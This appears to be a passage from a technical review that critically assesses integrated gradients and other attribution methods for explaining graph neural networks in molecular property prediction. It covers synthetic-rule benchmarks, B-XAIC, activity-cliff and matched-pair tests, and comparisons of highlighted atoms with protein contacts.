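To look for shortcuts in the network, McCloskey and colleagues took correctly classified molecules with high attribution scores on the wrong atoms, changed the structure around those atoms, and ran the network again. One molecule had an amine, an ether and a phenyl group, and the network gave it a 0.97 probability of satisfying the rule. Several atoms in its other rings had high scores, although they weren't part of the rule. After the researchers changed those atoms and inserted a carbon between them and the amine, the probability fell to 0.20, even though the edited molecule still satisfied the rule.

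A second example used a four-group rule that doesn't mention carbonyls. A carbonyl carbon had an unexpectedly high score, and changing its double bond to a single bond lowered the predicted probability from 0.97 to 0.018, although the molecule again still satisfied the rule. The researchers found at least one such failure for every rule without a high attribution AUC, and concluded that the networks hadn't learned those rules correctly.

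The predictions alone show that these failures are real errors of the networks. The failures are weaker evidence that IG located the shortcuts correctly, because McCloskey and colleagues selected the examples by hand and don't report how often edits to randomly chosen atoms would have worked equally well.

A larger test supplies part of the missing comparison. McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using Attribution to Decode Binding Mechanism in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, the journal version of the same study, added and removed atoms and bonds in nearly every way that valency allows, up to two edits per molecule. The resulting test sets are about 5,000 times larger than the original ones. These are the results for some of the networks:

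| Rule | Network | Attribution AUC | Model AUC, original molecules | Model AUC, edited molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene | Message passing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| No primary amine | Message passing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.944 |
| Fluorine and carbonyl | Message passing | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| Amine, ether and phenyl | Message passing | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.915 |
| Amine, ether and phenyl | Graph convolution | 0.70 | 0.995 | 0.992 |
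| Unbranched chain, amine and carbonyl, no ether | Message passing | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.812 |

The shortcut explanation fits the last row well, since that network has a low attribution AUC and makes many errors on edited molecules. It doesn't fit the row for fluorine and carbonyl, where the network ranks the edited molecules almost perfectly but has an attribution AUC of only 0.61. This low score may be largely due to IG itself. Matuszek and colleagues built a network by hand for the same two groups, so its rule is known exactly, and IG still reached only 0.71 on it.

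By contrast, the network for "no primary amine" has a perfect attribution AUC but handles the edited molecules less well. Across the 16 rules, the correlation between the attribution AUC and the model AUC on edited molecules is about 0.47 for each architecture. A low attribution AUC is therefore a useful warning that a network may have learned a shortcut, but it needs to be checked against the predictions.

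McCloskey and colleagues assume that IG scores reflect the network's behaviour, and use the attribution AUC to judge what the network has learned rather than to test IG itself. Later benchmarks use the same metric to rank explanation methods, which requires assuming instead that the networks have learned the rule.

### The ADRB2 case

The same approach can test whether a network trained on a set of real drug candidates would learn the right pattern if a particular hypothesis were true. A chemist writes the hypothesis as a rule, relabels the compounds by it, trains a network and examines the scores. The result doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true.

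McCloskey and colleagues tried this with compounds collected for the receptor ADRB2. They hypothesized that binding requires a benzene ring with a two-carbon chain leading to a positively charged secondary amine (NH₂⁺). The program checked that the ring and the chain with its amine were present, but not that they were joined. The network's model AUC was 1.0 on held-out molecules, but its attribution AUC was 0.11. Only the charged nitrogen consistently stood out.

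This suggested an easy way to fool the network. The network gave one molecule that satisfied the rule a probability of 0.999. After a small edit, the molecule no longer satisfied the rule, but the network still gave it 0.995. Such a shortcut can work on the test set if nearly all the compounds with the charged amine also have a benzene ring, because the ring then adds almost no information. McCloskey and colleagues didn't balance this dataset as they had balanced the 16 others.

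An attribution AUC of 0.11 is lower than this account alone would predict. The pattern has nine atoms: six in the ring, two in the chain and the nitrogen. If the nitrogen scored above every atom outside the pattern and the other eight scored no differently from those outside atoms, the AUC would be (1 + 8 × ½)/9 = 0.56. For it to be 1/9, or 0.11, those eight would have to score below every outside atom. The reported figure is an average over many molecules, so this need not hold for each one, but the ring and chain must usually have scored lower than the rest. Either the network treated them as evidence against binding or IG assigned credit to the wrong atoms, and the edited molecule doesn't show which.

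### The 2020 comparison of methods

Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used these tests to compare explanation methods. They reused four of the classification rules and added a solubility-related regression task and three tasks on artificial graphs. For each combination of task, method and architecture, they trained 195 networks with different configurations and evaluated the 10% that predicted best.

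Class activation mapping (CAM) came first overall, and they recommended IG as a good second choice. CAM works only if the network pools its atom vectors and then applies a single layer of weights. With a sum readout, the prediction is a sum over atoms, so each atom's score is just its own term:

CAM score of atom v = w · hᵥ

Here hᵥ is the atom's final vector and w is the list of output weights. There is no baseline or path. In the toy network for ethanol, the final vectors are (2, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and the weights are −0.1 for carbon and 0.5 for oxygen.

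| Atom in ethanol | CAM | IG |
|---|---|---|
| CH₃ carbon | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| CH₂ carbon | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| OH oxygen | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CAM gives the CH₂ carbon a positive score because that atom's final vector contains the oxygen's message. CAM therefore credits the atoms where information ends up, whereas IG traces it back to the atoms where it started. The difference may matter little in a benzene ring, since most messages travel between ring atoms.

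CAM and IG were more accurate than the other methods across most tasks and architectures, though the ranking depended on the network. Simple graph convolutional networks gave the best explanations, while Graph Nets, which have an extra vector for the whole molecule, gave highly variable ones. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues suspect that this vector mixes up information that belongs to individual atoms.

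They also observed that attribution accuracy declined late in training, even when the network showed no sign of overfitting. The method and the task stayed the same, so the decline must come from changes inside the network that don't show up in its test accuracy.

They also damaged the training data to see whether the explanations would reflect it. In one experiment they shuffled a growing share of the labels, which made the networks less accurate, and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation from −1 to 1, between the networks' accuracy and the attribution AUC. They took a high value as evidence that the explanations were faithful, and CAM scored highest. This criterion is debatable, because a network trained on noisy labels may still rely on the right atoms but predict with less confidence. A faithful method would then keep its high AUC even as accuracy fell.

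A second experiment added a known shortcut to the training data. The label depended only on group P, but a growing share of the positive molecules also contained group Q. As Q becomes a more reliable sign of a positive label, a faithful method should increasingly highlight both groups. CAM and IG followed this change best in graph convolutional and message-passing networks. This design separates the network's behaviour from the method's better than a fixed rule does, because the experimenters control the shortcut's strength. But if P and Q always occur together, a network may rely on just one of them, and the test would then penalize a correct explanation.

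Finally, they made 1,600 small edits that changed neither the motif nor the predicted class. The average change in attribution AUC was close to zero for every method, and CAM's AUC varied least. These results established IG as a solid general-purpose choice, but only with the null-graph baseline and for mostly simple motifs.

### B-XAIC: what if there is nothing to find?

In the earlier tests, a method could do well by ranking the motif atoms first in molecules that contain the motif. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, also tested what happens when the motif is absent. Their benchmark has 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds, and seven yes-or-no tasks:

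- does the molecule contain boron?
- does it contain phosphorus?
- does it contain a halogen, such as chlorine?
- does it contain an indole, a benzene ring fused to a five-membered ring with a nitrogen?
- does it contain one of 480 fragments, known as PAINS, that often cause false positives in drug screening?
- does it have more than four rings?
- does it have a ring of more than six atoms?

If the motif is present, they calculate the attribution AUC as before. If it is absent, they expect all atoms to have similar scores and check for outliers. Let Q₁ and Q₃ be the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of a molecule's scores. An atom is an outlier if its score lies outside the range

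Q₁ − 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁)

A molecule scores 1 if it has no outliers and 0 otherwise. The next table shows averages over the seven tasks for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a common GNN that sums the vectors of neighbouring atoms.

| Method | Attribution AUC, motif present | Share without outliers, motif absent |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Plain gradient | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.83 | 0.54 |
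| Guided backpropagation | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The first five methods use gradients, and the last three mask or perturb parts of the graph. IG finds motifs about as well as the other gradient methods but no better than the plain gradient, despite its stronger theoretical basis. It does poorly on molecules that lack the motif, highlighting at least one atom in most of them. For PAINS, only 7 percent of these molecules have no outlier.

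The exact ranking may not be reliable. When the motif is present, IG scored 0.72 and deconvolution 0.54 in an earlier version of the benchmark, compared with 0.85 and 0.81 in the current one. Proszewska and colleagues also don't state which baseline or how many steps they used for IG. Without the baseline, the second column is hard to interpret, because the baseline determines what a negative molecule's scores must add up to.

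The outlier test also ignores the size of the scores. Suppose that, for a boron detector, each of a molecule's 20 carbons scores 0 and its only chlorine scores 0.01. Both quartiles are 0, so the chlorine is an outlier and the explanation fails, even though 0.01 would hardly affect the prediction. The test is deliberately coarse, since different methods produce scores on very different scales. IG still does poorly on it. Random scores drawn from a bell curve would pass roughly 70 to 80 percent of the time for a molecule of about 35 atoms, the benchmark's average. When Proszewska and colleagues doubled the width of the allowed margins, IG passed 70 percent of the time but still came last of the ten methods in that comparison.

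They attribute the problem to the network's sensitivity, which can differ between atoms even when none of them belongs to the motif. If so, an uneven heatmap may describe the network correctly, but a chemist would be wrong to read its brightest atom as a sign of the motif.

### How B-XAIC separates the network from the method

Proszewska and colleagues took several steps to rule out faulty networks as the reason for low scores. The simplest was to score explanations only for molecules the network had classified correctly, which hardly changed the results for IG. But the networks of McCloskey and colleagues made correct predictions through shortcuts, so this step alone can't rule out faulty networks.

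They also replaced the motif's atoms with carbon and kept the original labels. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100, fell from above 99 to below 1 for boron, phosphorus and halogens, from 99 to 9 for indole, and from 94 to 40 for PAINS. The networks therefore rely on at least some of the motif's atoms, but not necessarily all of them. The ADRB2 network, for example, would probably have passed this check, because replacing the charged nitrogen with carbon would remove the atom it seemed to rely on.

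Proszewska and colleagues ran a more convincing test on molecules made by combining atoms at random, which separated motifs from the fragments that usually accompany them. The network still recognized boron, phosphorus, halogens and indole in 98 to 100 percent of cases, even though many of the molecules were chemically impossible. It therefore probably doesn't rely on a motif's usual surroundings in these four tasks. They did not run this test for PAINS or the two ring tasks, which are also the hardest to explain.

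For a more direct comparison, they calculated exact Shapley values. They could do this only for small molecules (22 to 100 molecules per task) because the number of atom subsets doubles with each added atom. An exact calculation has no integration path or sampling error, so it gives an idea of how much of the shortfall comes from the network.

| Task | Attribution AUC, exact Shapley values | Lowest value for any molecule |
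|---|---|---|
| Boron | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phosphorus | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halogens | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Indole | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| PAINS | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Large rings | 0.76 | 0.54 |

IG reached 0.69 for PAINS and 0.67 for large rings on the full test set. The molecules differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that most of the shortfall on these two tasks would remain even with a perfect calculation. The likely cause is how the network responds to incomplete molecules. The exact values aren't a neutral standard either, because they come from deleting atoms, which creates fragments that the network never saw in training.

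Comparing different architectures supports the same conclusion. On the three single-element tasks, explanation quality barely correlated with F1 score, since nearly all the networks solved the task. On the four structural tasks, networks that predicted better also had better explanations, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.93. A low attribution AUC on a hard task is therefore at least partly due to the network.

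### Good rankings, unreliable sizes and signs

The attribution AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For butanone, it stays at 0.83 if we multiply every score by 100 or subtract 0.2 from every score, even though the subtraction changes the carbonyl carbon's score from 0.10 to −0.10 and the total from 0.62 to −0.38. The AUC would also be the same for the two additive networks, which rank ethanol's atoms identically but give carbon opposite signs.

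Reversing the signs for forbidden groups doesn't solve this. If a molecule's amine has a score of 0.1 and all its other atoms have 0.2, the amine ranks lowest and the AUC for "no primary amine" is 1. Yet the amine's score is positive, so a reader would wrongly conclude that it raised the prediction.

In a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating GNN Explainer Faithfulness in Molecular Property Prediction Using Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency*, Pajari (2024) ran IG with a zero baseline and 200 steps on a network that detects benzene rings. The attribution AUC was 0.948, so the ring atoms nearly always ranked near the top. But when the software draws a molecule, it highlights only the atoms that score above a cutoff. With the standard cutoff, IG identified only 20 percent of the correct atoms, and 59 percent of the atoms it highlighted were wrong. The network classified just 75 percent of molecules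 correctly, so a high attribution AUC doesn't require an accurate network.

A different cutoff might have produced a much better heatmap, but a chemist with unlabelled data has no known answer to guide the choice. The cutoff affects the heatmap's colours but not the AUC.

B-XAIC can also be used to check the sizes of attributions. When a rule requires all nine atoms of an indole, each atom's exact Shapley value for the rule is 1/9. Proszewska and colleagues compared the trained network's numerical effects with those of the rules, including the joint effects of groups of atoms. For boron, the exact Shapley values ranked the atoms perfectly, but the network's effects were still far from the rule's. The network's decision depended on many combinations of atoms, although the rule depends on boron alone.

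For continuous properties, *Ground truth explanation dataset for chemical property prediction on molecular graphs* provides more than five million reference values for individual atoms and bonds. The values are for the HOMO-LUMO gap, the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals. Each value comes from chemical operations applied to existing data, so it has a size and a sign as well as a rank. The values describe the chemistry rather than any particular network, so even a perfect explanation of an inaccurate network would differ from them.

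## Does the method explain measured differences between real compounds?

Chemists can measure the solubility or potency of two similar compounds and ask whether an explanation accounts for the difference, even though nobody can measure how much a single atom contributes to either property.

### What a pair of compounds can test

In a matched pair, one compound might have a chlorine where the other has a methyl group, and be 1.2 log units (about 16 times) more potent. If the shared core contributes equally to both, the chlorine should score higher than the methyl group. If the network also predicts the difference accurately, the two scores should differ by about 1.2.

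An activity cliff is a pair of similar compounds with a large difference in potency. Chemists often express potency as an IC₅₀, the concentration that halves the target's activity. A common threshold for a cliff is a tenfold difference in IC₅₀, or one unit of pIC₅₀ = −log₁₀ IC₅₀. Measurement error rarely produces a difference this large, so cliffs are useful for testing IG. However, networks often fail to predict cliffs, and IG can't explain a difference that the network doesn't predict.

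The weak point of these tests is their assumption about the core. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization*, note that swapping a fragment can affect distant atoms electronically, change the molecule's shape or alter how the core binds to the protein. They therefore use the expected atom scores as a rule of thumb for comparing methods over many pairs, not as the truth about any one compound.

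Ji gives the example of a pump that removes drugs from cells and recognizes molecules with two suitable hydrogen-bond acceptors. Replacing a pyrimidine ring with a methylimidazole adds a strong acceptor, which makes an acceptor in the core matter too. A correct explanation would change the core's scores, but a matched-pair test would count that change as an error.

### From examples to a benchmark

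Jiménez-Luna, Skalic and colleagues (2021), in *Coloring Molecules with Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Preclinical Relevance Assessment*, applied IG to GNNs for four properties that matter for a drug's safety and its behaviour in the body:

- binding to proteins in blood plasma
- blocking of the hERG channel, which can disturb the heart's rhythm
- passive permeability, the ability to cross membranes unaided
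- inhibition of cytochrome P450, a family of enzymes that break down drugs

IG reportedly highlighted structures known to matter for these properties and correctly identified property cliffs. These results are encouraging, but we can't tell from agreement with known chemistry how often the method fails.

Jiménez-Luna and two of the same colleagues addressed this in *Benchmarking molecular feature attribution methods with activity cliffs* (2022). They noted that quantitative tests had so far only checked whether methods could find known substructures. Their benchmark covers 723 protein targets. For each pair of compounds that forms an activity cliff, a program finds the largest structure the two share. The remaining atoms are labelled positive in the more potent compound and negative in the less potent one.

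Classical machine-learning models tended to produce better atom scores than deep networks, and no attribution method gave consistently good results on unseen examples.

The labels are flawed because they depend on the comparison compound. If a compound is more potent with a chlorine than with a methyl group, but less potent than with a CF₃ group, the chlorine is labeled positive in one pair and negative in the other, so a single heatmap can't match both labels.

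### Getting the direction right on 350 targets

To avoid this problem, Amara, Rodríguez-Pérez and Jiménez-Luna (2023), in *Explaining compound activity predictions with a substructure-aware loss for graph neural networks*, relied mainly on a measure called global direction. It compares the average scores of the atoms that differ between two compounds A and B. A pair counts as correct if

sign(average score in A − average score in B) = sign(measured activity of A − measured activity of B)

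Random scores would be right about half the time. The measure ignores the size of the difference, and it uses average scores, which can put IG at a disadvantage. Suppose A's fragment has two atoms that score 0.3 each and B's has five that score 0.2 each. A's fragment has the higher average, but B's has the higher sum, 1.0 against 0.6. Completeness concerns sums, so global direction can count a pair as wrong even when the fragments' total scores are in the right order.

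Amara and colleagues kept the 350 targets that had at least 50 training pairs and made sure that no compound appeared in both training and test pairs. For each target, they applied IG and several other methods to a GNN, including Grad-CAM, which resembles CAM but uses gradients in place of the output weights. As a control, they trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The forests took as input a fingerprint, a list of the small atom neighbourhoods in a molecule. To score an atom, they replaced it with an atom type absent from the data, recalculated the fingerprint and recorded the change in the prediction.

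The simple masking method with random forests had the best global direction score. For GNNs, CAM and masking did best, ahead of IG. The random forests and the standard GNNs had nearly the same average prediction error, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain the random forests' better result. Masking also suits this test because it measures how the prediction changes when an atom is altered. All methods did worse when the two compounds shared more than 85 to 90 percent of their structure, as compounds often do when chemists refine a drug candidate.

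### Training the network to credit the right atoms

Amara and colleagues then tried to improve the explanations by changing how the GNN learns. They added a loss for each training pair:

L = [P(differing atoms of A) − P(differing atoms of B) − (y_A − y_B)]²

Here y_A and y_B are the measured activities, and P is the network's prediction from the differing atoms' final vectors alone. The loss is zero if these atoms account for the whole measured difference. Only training requires pairs, so the network can also explain a compound with no similar compounds in the data.

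Training on pairs could help by itself, because it shows the network more combinations of compounds. Amara and colleagues controlled for this with another set of GNNs, which learned the differences between whole-molecule predictions. The table shows average test results over the 350 targets.

| Model | Prediction error (RMSE, log units) | Correlation with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.35 | 0.95 |
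| GNN, standard loss | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| GNN, loss on whole-molecule differences | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| GNN, loss on differing atoms | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The loss on the differing atoms improved global direction for 60 to 66 percent of the targets, depending on the attribution method, but it raised the average prediction error by more than a third. Even with this loss, the random forests had better explanations.

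CAM, Grad-CAM and gradient × input improved the most with the new loss. IG's improvement was clearer when targets with many pairs received more weight. CAM may have improved more than IG because it uses the final atom vectors, which the new loss acts on. IG traces the credit back to the input features, and some of the information in a differing atom's final vector comes from the core.

For one compound that binds to the blood-clotting protein factor Xa, the differing atoms should have scored positive. Their average IG score was −0.27 with the standard loss and +0.39 with the new one. IG was applied the same way both times, so the improvement came from changing the network. A chemist who wants to explain an existing model would have to replace it to get this improvement.

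Shi and colleagues continued this work on six kinases, enzymes that cancer drugs often target. They used losses on both the shared and the differing atoms, then added a penalty that can suppress the weights for either group as a whole. On three of the kinases, the penalty raised global direction by 8 percent for IG and 47 percent for CAM. It also reduced the prediction error, so better explanations don't have to make a network less accurate.

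These results come from small datasets. Each kinase has 63 to 216 compounds, which form up to 11,210 pairs, so the same compounds appear many times. Shi and colleagues assigned each pair to the training or test set by its first compound only, so the second compound in a test pair could also appear in the training set. They acknowledge that having similar compounds in both sets can make the results look too good.

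### MolLedger: scores that add up by design

Global direction checks only the sign. Ji's study compares the sizes of the scores with measured differences in 11 properties related to how the body absorbs, distributes and breaks down drugs. The data cover 14,539 molecules. All molecules with the same ring framework went into the same split, so the test molecules have frameworks that the network hadn't seen in training.

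Its new model, MolLedger, is the additive network mentioned earlier, which sums one score per atom:

prediction = Σᵢ s(Aᵢ, c)

Aᵢ is atom i's final vector, s is a small network, and c summarizes the whole molecule in eight numbers. The summary lets an atom's score depend on distant parts of the molecule. Removing it nearly doubled the average prediction error for kinetic solubility.

Ji uses the term "anchor" for the chemical quantity that the scores come to correlate with. For most properties, the anchor is an atom's contribution to fat solubility, but for the two that describe how drugs cross a layer of intestinal cells, it is polar surface area.

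Ji, the study's sole author, designed both MolLedger and the tests, and so has an interest in the new model. In one test, Ji checked whether atoms with an expected property score higher than others, using the same calculation as the attribution AUC. For permeability, where hydrogen-bond donors should score low, MolLedger reached 0.94 and IG 0.59. Without the anchor, MolLedger reached 0.66, so most of its advantage comes from the anchor, which already singles out polar atoms, including hydrogen-bond donors.

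### Leakage and measured differences

Ji constructed matched pairs by cutting molecules at a single bond and looking for others with the same core. The atom next to the cut counts as part of the swapped fragment, because its surroundings change. Let ΔC be the difference between the two molecules' summed core scores, and ΔS the same difference for the swapped fragments. Leakage is the share of the change that falls on the core:

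leakage = |ΔC| / (|ΔC| + |ΔS|)

The second measure compares the fragments' scores with the laboratory result:

explained error = |ΔS − (y_A − y_B)|

The next table gives the averages for six of the 11 properties. IG explains an ordinary GNN with a single readout, and the last column shows how well that GNN predicts the differences. All errors are on logarithmic scales.

| Property | Leakage, IG | Leakage, MolLedger | Explained error, IG | Explained error, MolLedger | Prediction error of the GNN |
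|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogD | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Kinetic solubility | 0.46 | 0.43 | 2.28 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Clearance, mouse liver cells | 0.33 | 0.29 | 3.03 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| Clearance, human liver cells | 0.45 | 0.28 | 1.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Permeability | 0.26 | 0.48 | 3.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Aqueous solubility | 0.16 | 0.25 | 4.01 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

IG leaks less than MolLedger on five of the 11 properties, including the last two in the table, but its explained error is larger on all 11. For aqueous solubility, the GNN's predictions of the measured differences are off by 0.31 on average, while the fragments' IG scores are off by 4.01.

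The figures for Grad-CAM suggest that IG's poor result has a cause other than leakage, which Ji blames. Grad-CAM leaks more than IG on every property and has a larger completeness gap, but its explained error is smaller on every property. For aqueous solubility, Grad-CAM's explained error is 1.00.

The likely cause is the difference between the two baseline predictions, which Ji's measure leaves out. Suppose compound B has four more atoms than A, and the network correctly predicts that B is less soluble by 0.5. If the larger skeleton lowers the baseline prediction by 3.0, B's atom scores must total 2.5 more than A's. Even if the whole increase falls on the swapped fragment, so that leakage is zero, the fragment appears to increase solubility by 2.5. The explained error is then 3.0, although the predicted difference is exactly right and IG satisfies completeness. Grad-CAM avoids this problem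 because its reference point sets the final atom vectors to zero, which gives the same prediction for every skeleton.

The variation between training runs supports the same conclusion. Ji trained the GNN three times from different random starting points. For permeability, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.01 for the error of the predicted differences, but 3.05 for IG's explained error. The three networks probably make similar predictions for real molecules but different ones for the zero-feature baselines.

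The explained error therefore gives chemists reason to be cautious about reading a fragment's IG score as its effect on the property. It is weaker evidence against IG itself, because a user could report the difference between baselines separately or train the baselines toward a common prediction. Ji didn't test either option.

### Right about mouse clearance, wrong about logD

Ji also examined individual pairs, mostly those with the largest measured change for their property. These are Ji's judgements of the IG scores:

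| Property | Swap | Assessment of IG |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance, mouse liver cells | Furan to hydroxyethyl | Correct for both fragments |
| Permeability | Pyrimidine to methoxy | Apparently correct |
| Aqueous solubility | Hydrogen to hydroxyl | Correct, like every other method |
| LogD | Piperazine to methylthiophene | Wrong: negative scores on both fragments |
| Kinetic solubility | Methylthiophene to nitrile | Wrong: positive scores on both fragments |
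| Clearance, human liver cells | Aminopropyl chain to azetidine | Wrong for both fragments |
| Efflux | Methylimidazole to pyrimidine | Scores spread around both rings |

In the mouse example, liver enzymes readily attack the furan ring, while the polar hydroxyl group makes it harder for the compound to enter liver cells. Both effects help explain why the second compound is cleared more slowly, and only IG and MolLedger captured both.

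The swap replaces a hydrophilic ring with a lipophilic one, so logD rises. IG gave both rings negative scores. The signs alone don't settle whether IG explained the change, although they look wrong to a chemist. If the hydrophilic ring scored −0.9 and the lipophilic ring −0.1, the difference would still be a rise of 0.8.

These examples show what can go wrong, but they are too few to estimate how often IG is right. On the same GNN, different methods sometimes gave opposite signs to the same fragment. For kinetic solubility, only MolLedger and a method based on replacing atoms gave every atom in both fragments the expected sign.

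### Replacing atoms instead of fading them in

The atom-replacement method comes from WISP, a workflow that Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026) introduced in *When machine learning models learn chemistry I*. WISP uses matched pairs to measure how well an explanation method works. Its own atom-replacement method scores each atom by swapping it for other elements and averaging the changes in the prediction. It needs no gradients, so it works with many kinds of model.

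The replacements available for an atom can distort its score. In the mouse example, the furan ring's oxygen has only one valid replacement, sulfur, which turns the ring into a thiophene. Liver enzymes attack thiophene too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the furan's oxygen matters. The oxygen received a negative score, although the furan speeds up clearance.

In Ji's tests, the replacement method ranked atoms with expected chemical properties better than IG did on all four properties examined. For hydrophobic atoms and logD, it scored 0.80 and IG scored 0.69. But its explained error was larger than IG's on nine of the 11 properties. Each score describes a separate replacement, so adding the scores of a fragment's atoms can count the same effect several times. The method is better suited to estimating the effect of changing one atom than to dividing up the difference between two compounds.

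### Similar networks, opposite signs

Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning*, applied IG to a series of compounds related to verubecestat, a drug candidate that inhibits the BACE1 enzyme. They compared two GNNs, one that weights messages from neighbouring atoms in the ordinary way and one that calculates the weights with a simulated quantum circuit. Both models' rankings of the compounds agreed well with the measured activities (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.83).

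IG gave a ring with a fluorine attached a positive score in the quantum version and a negative score in the ordinary one. Laboratory measurements support the positive score, since they show that adding the fluorine at this position improves binding.

Another fluorine, on a different ring, makes the compound about five times (0.7 log units) more potent. Neither network's IG score for this fluorine was positive. The measurement compares the fluorine with a hydrogen, whereas the IG score compares the molecule with its baseline, so the two signs don't have to agree. To find out whether the network or the explanation is wrong, one would first check whether the network predicts the fivefold gain.

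Networks with similar accuracy can give different explanations, even within a single series of compounds. Comparing the signs of the scores across several trained networks would show which scores depend on the choice of network.

### Do high-scoring atoms touch the protein?

Mahindran and colleagues instead used the three-dimensional structures of drugs bound to proteins as evidence. Their GNN receives the drug and the protein as separate graphs, with no information about how they fit together. If the explanations still pick out the atoms that touch the protein, the network may have learned something about binding.

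They looked at consensus atoms, those that all four gradient methods they tested, including IG, ranked in the top half of a drug's atoms by importance. The methods agreed only modestly, and they rarely agreed on the top tenth of atoms, where the overlap fell to about 0.01.

The main result covers 759 structures of kinases with bound drugs and 161 structures of G-protein-coupled receptors, a large family of proteins in cell membranes. The table shows what share of the drug atoms within a given distance of the binding pocket were consensus atoms.

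| Distance from the pocket | Kinases | G-protein-coupled receptors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 Å | 76% | 33% |
| Up to 3 Å | 15% | 15% |
| Up to 4 Å | 13% | 11% |

The 76 percent in the abstract refers to the drug atoms closest to the protein, though it can be misread as the share of consensus atoms within 2 Å of the pocket. That share could only grow as the distance limit widened, and the reported figures fall.

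Mahindran and colleagues don't report how often other atoms are consensus atoms, which would be a fair control. We can estimate this from the overlap between the methods. An overlap of 0.15 means that roughly 10 to 15 percent of all the atoms in a drug are consensus atoms. The shares within 3 and 4 Å are about the same, so consensus atoms are not clearly enriched at these distances.

Only the 2 Å figure stands out, and it is probably based on few atoms. Two non-hydrogen atoms rarely come that close unless they share a covalent bond. Mahindran and colleagues use 4 Å as the upper limit for a direct contact, and at that distance the enrichment has disappeared.

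The link could also be spurious because the consensus atoms tend to lie near the outside of the drug, where atoms are more likely to touch the protein whether or not the network has learned anything about binding. A better control would pick random atoms that match the consensus atoms in element and distance from the drug's centre. Running the four methods on a network with random weights would test whether training matters.

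Mahindran and colleagues split their data at random because their networks performed poorly on unfamiliar compounds, and they acknowledge that this lets information leak from the training set into the test set. For kinases, the mean squared error was 0.17 with the random split but 0.59 when the test compounds had new core structures. The network's predictions may therefore depend on familiarity with the drugs and proteins rather than on features that help them bind.

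Even with better controls, an atom's proximity to the protein would be indirect evidence that it contributes to binding. An atom can touch the protein without strengthening the binding, and a distant atom can strengthen it by holding the drug in the right shape. To find out which atoms contribute, a chemist would have to replace them and measure how strongly the new compounds bind.
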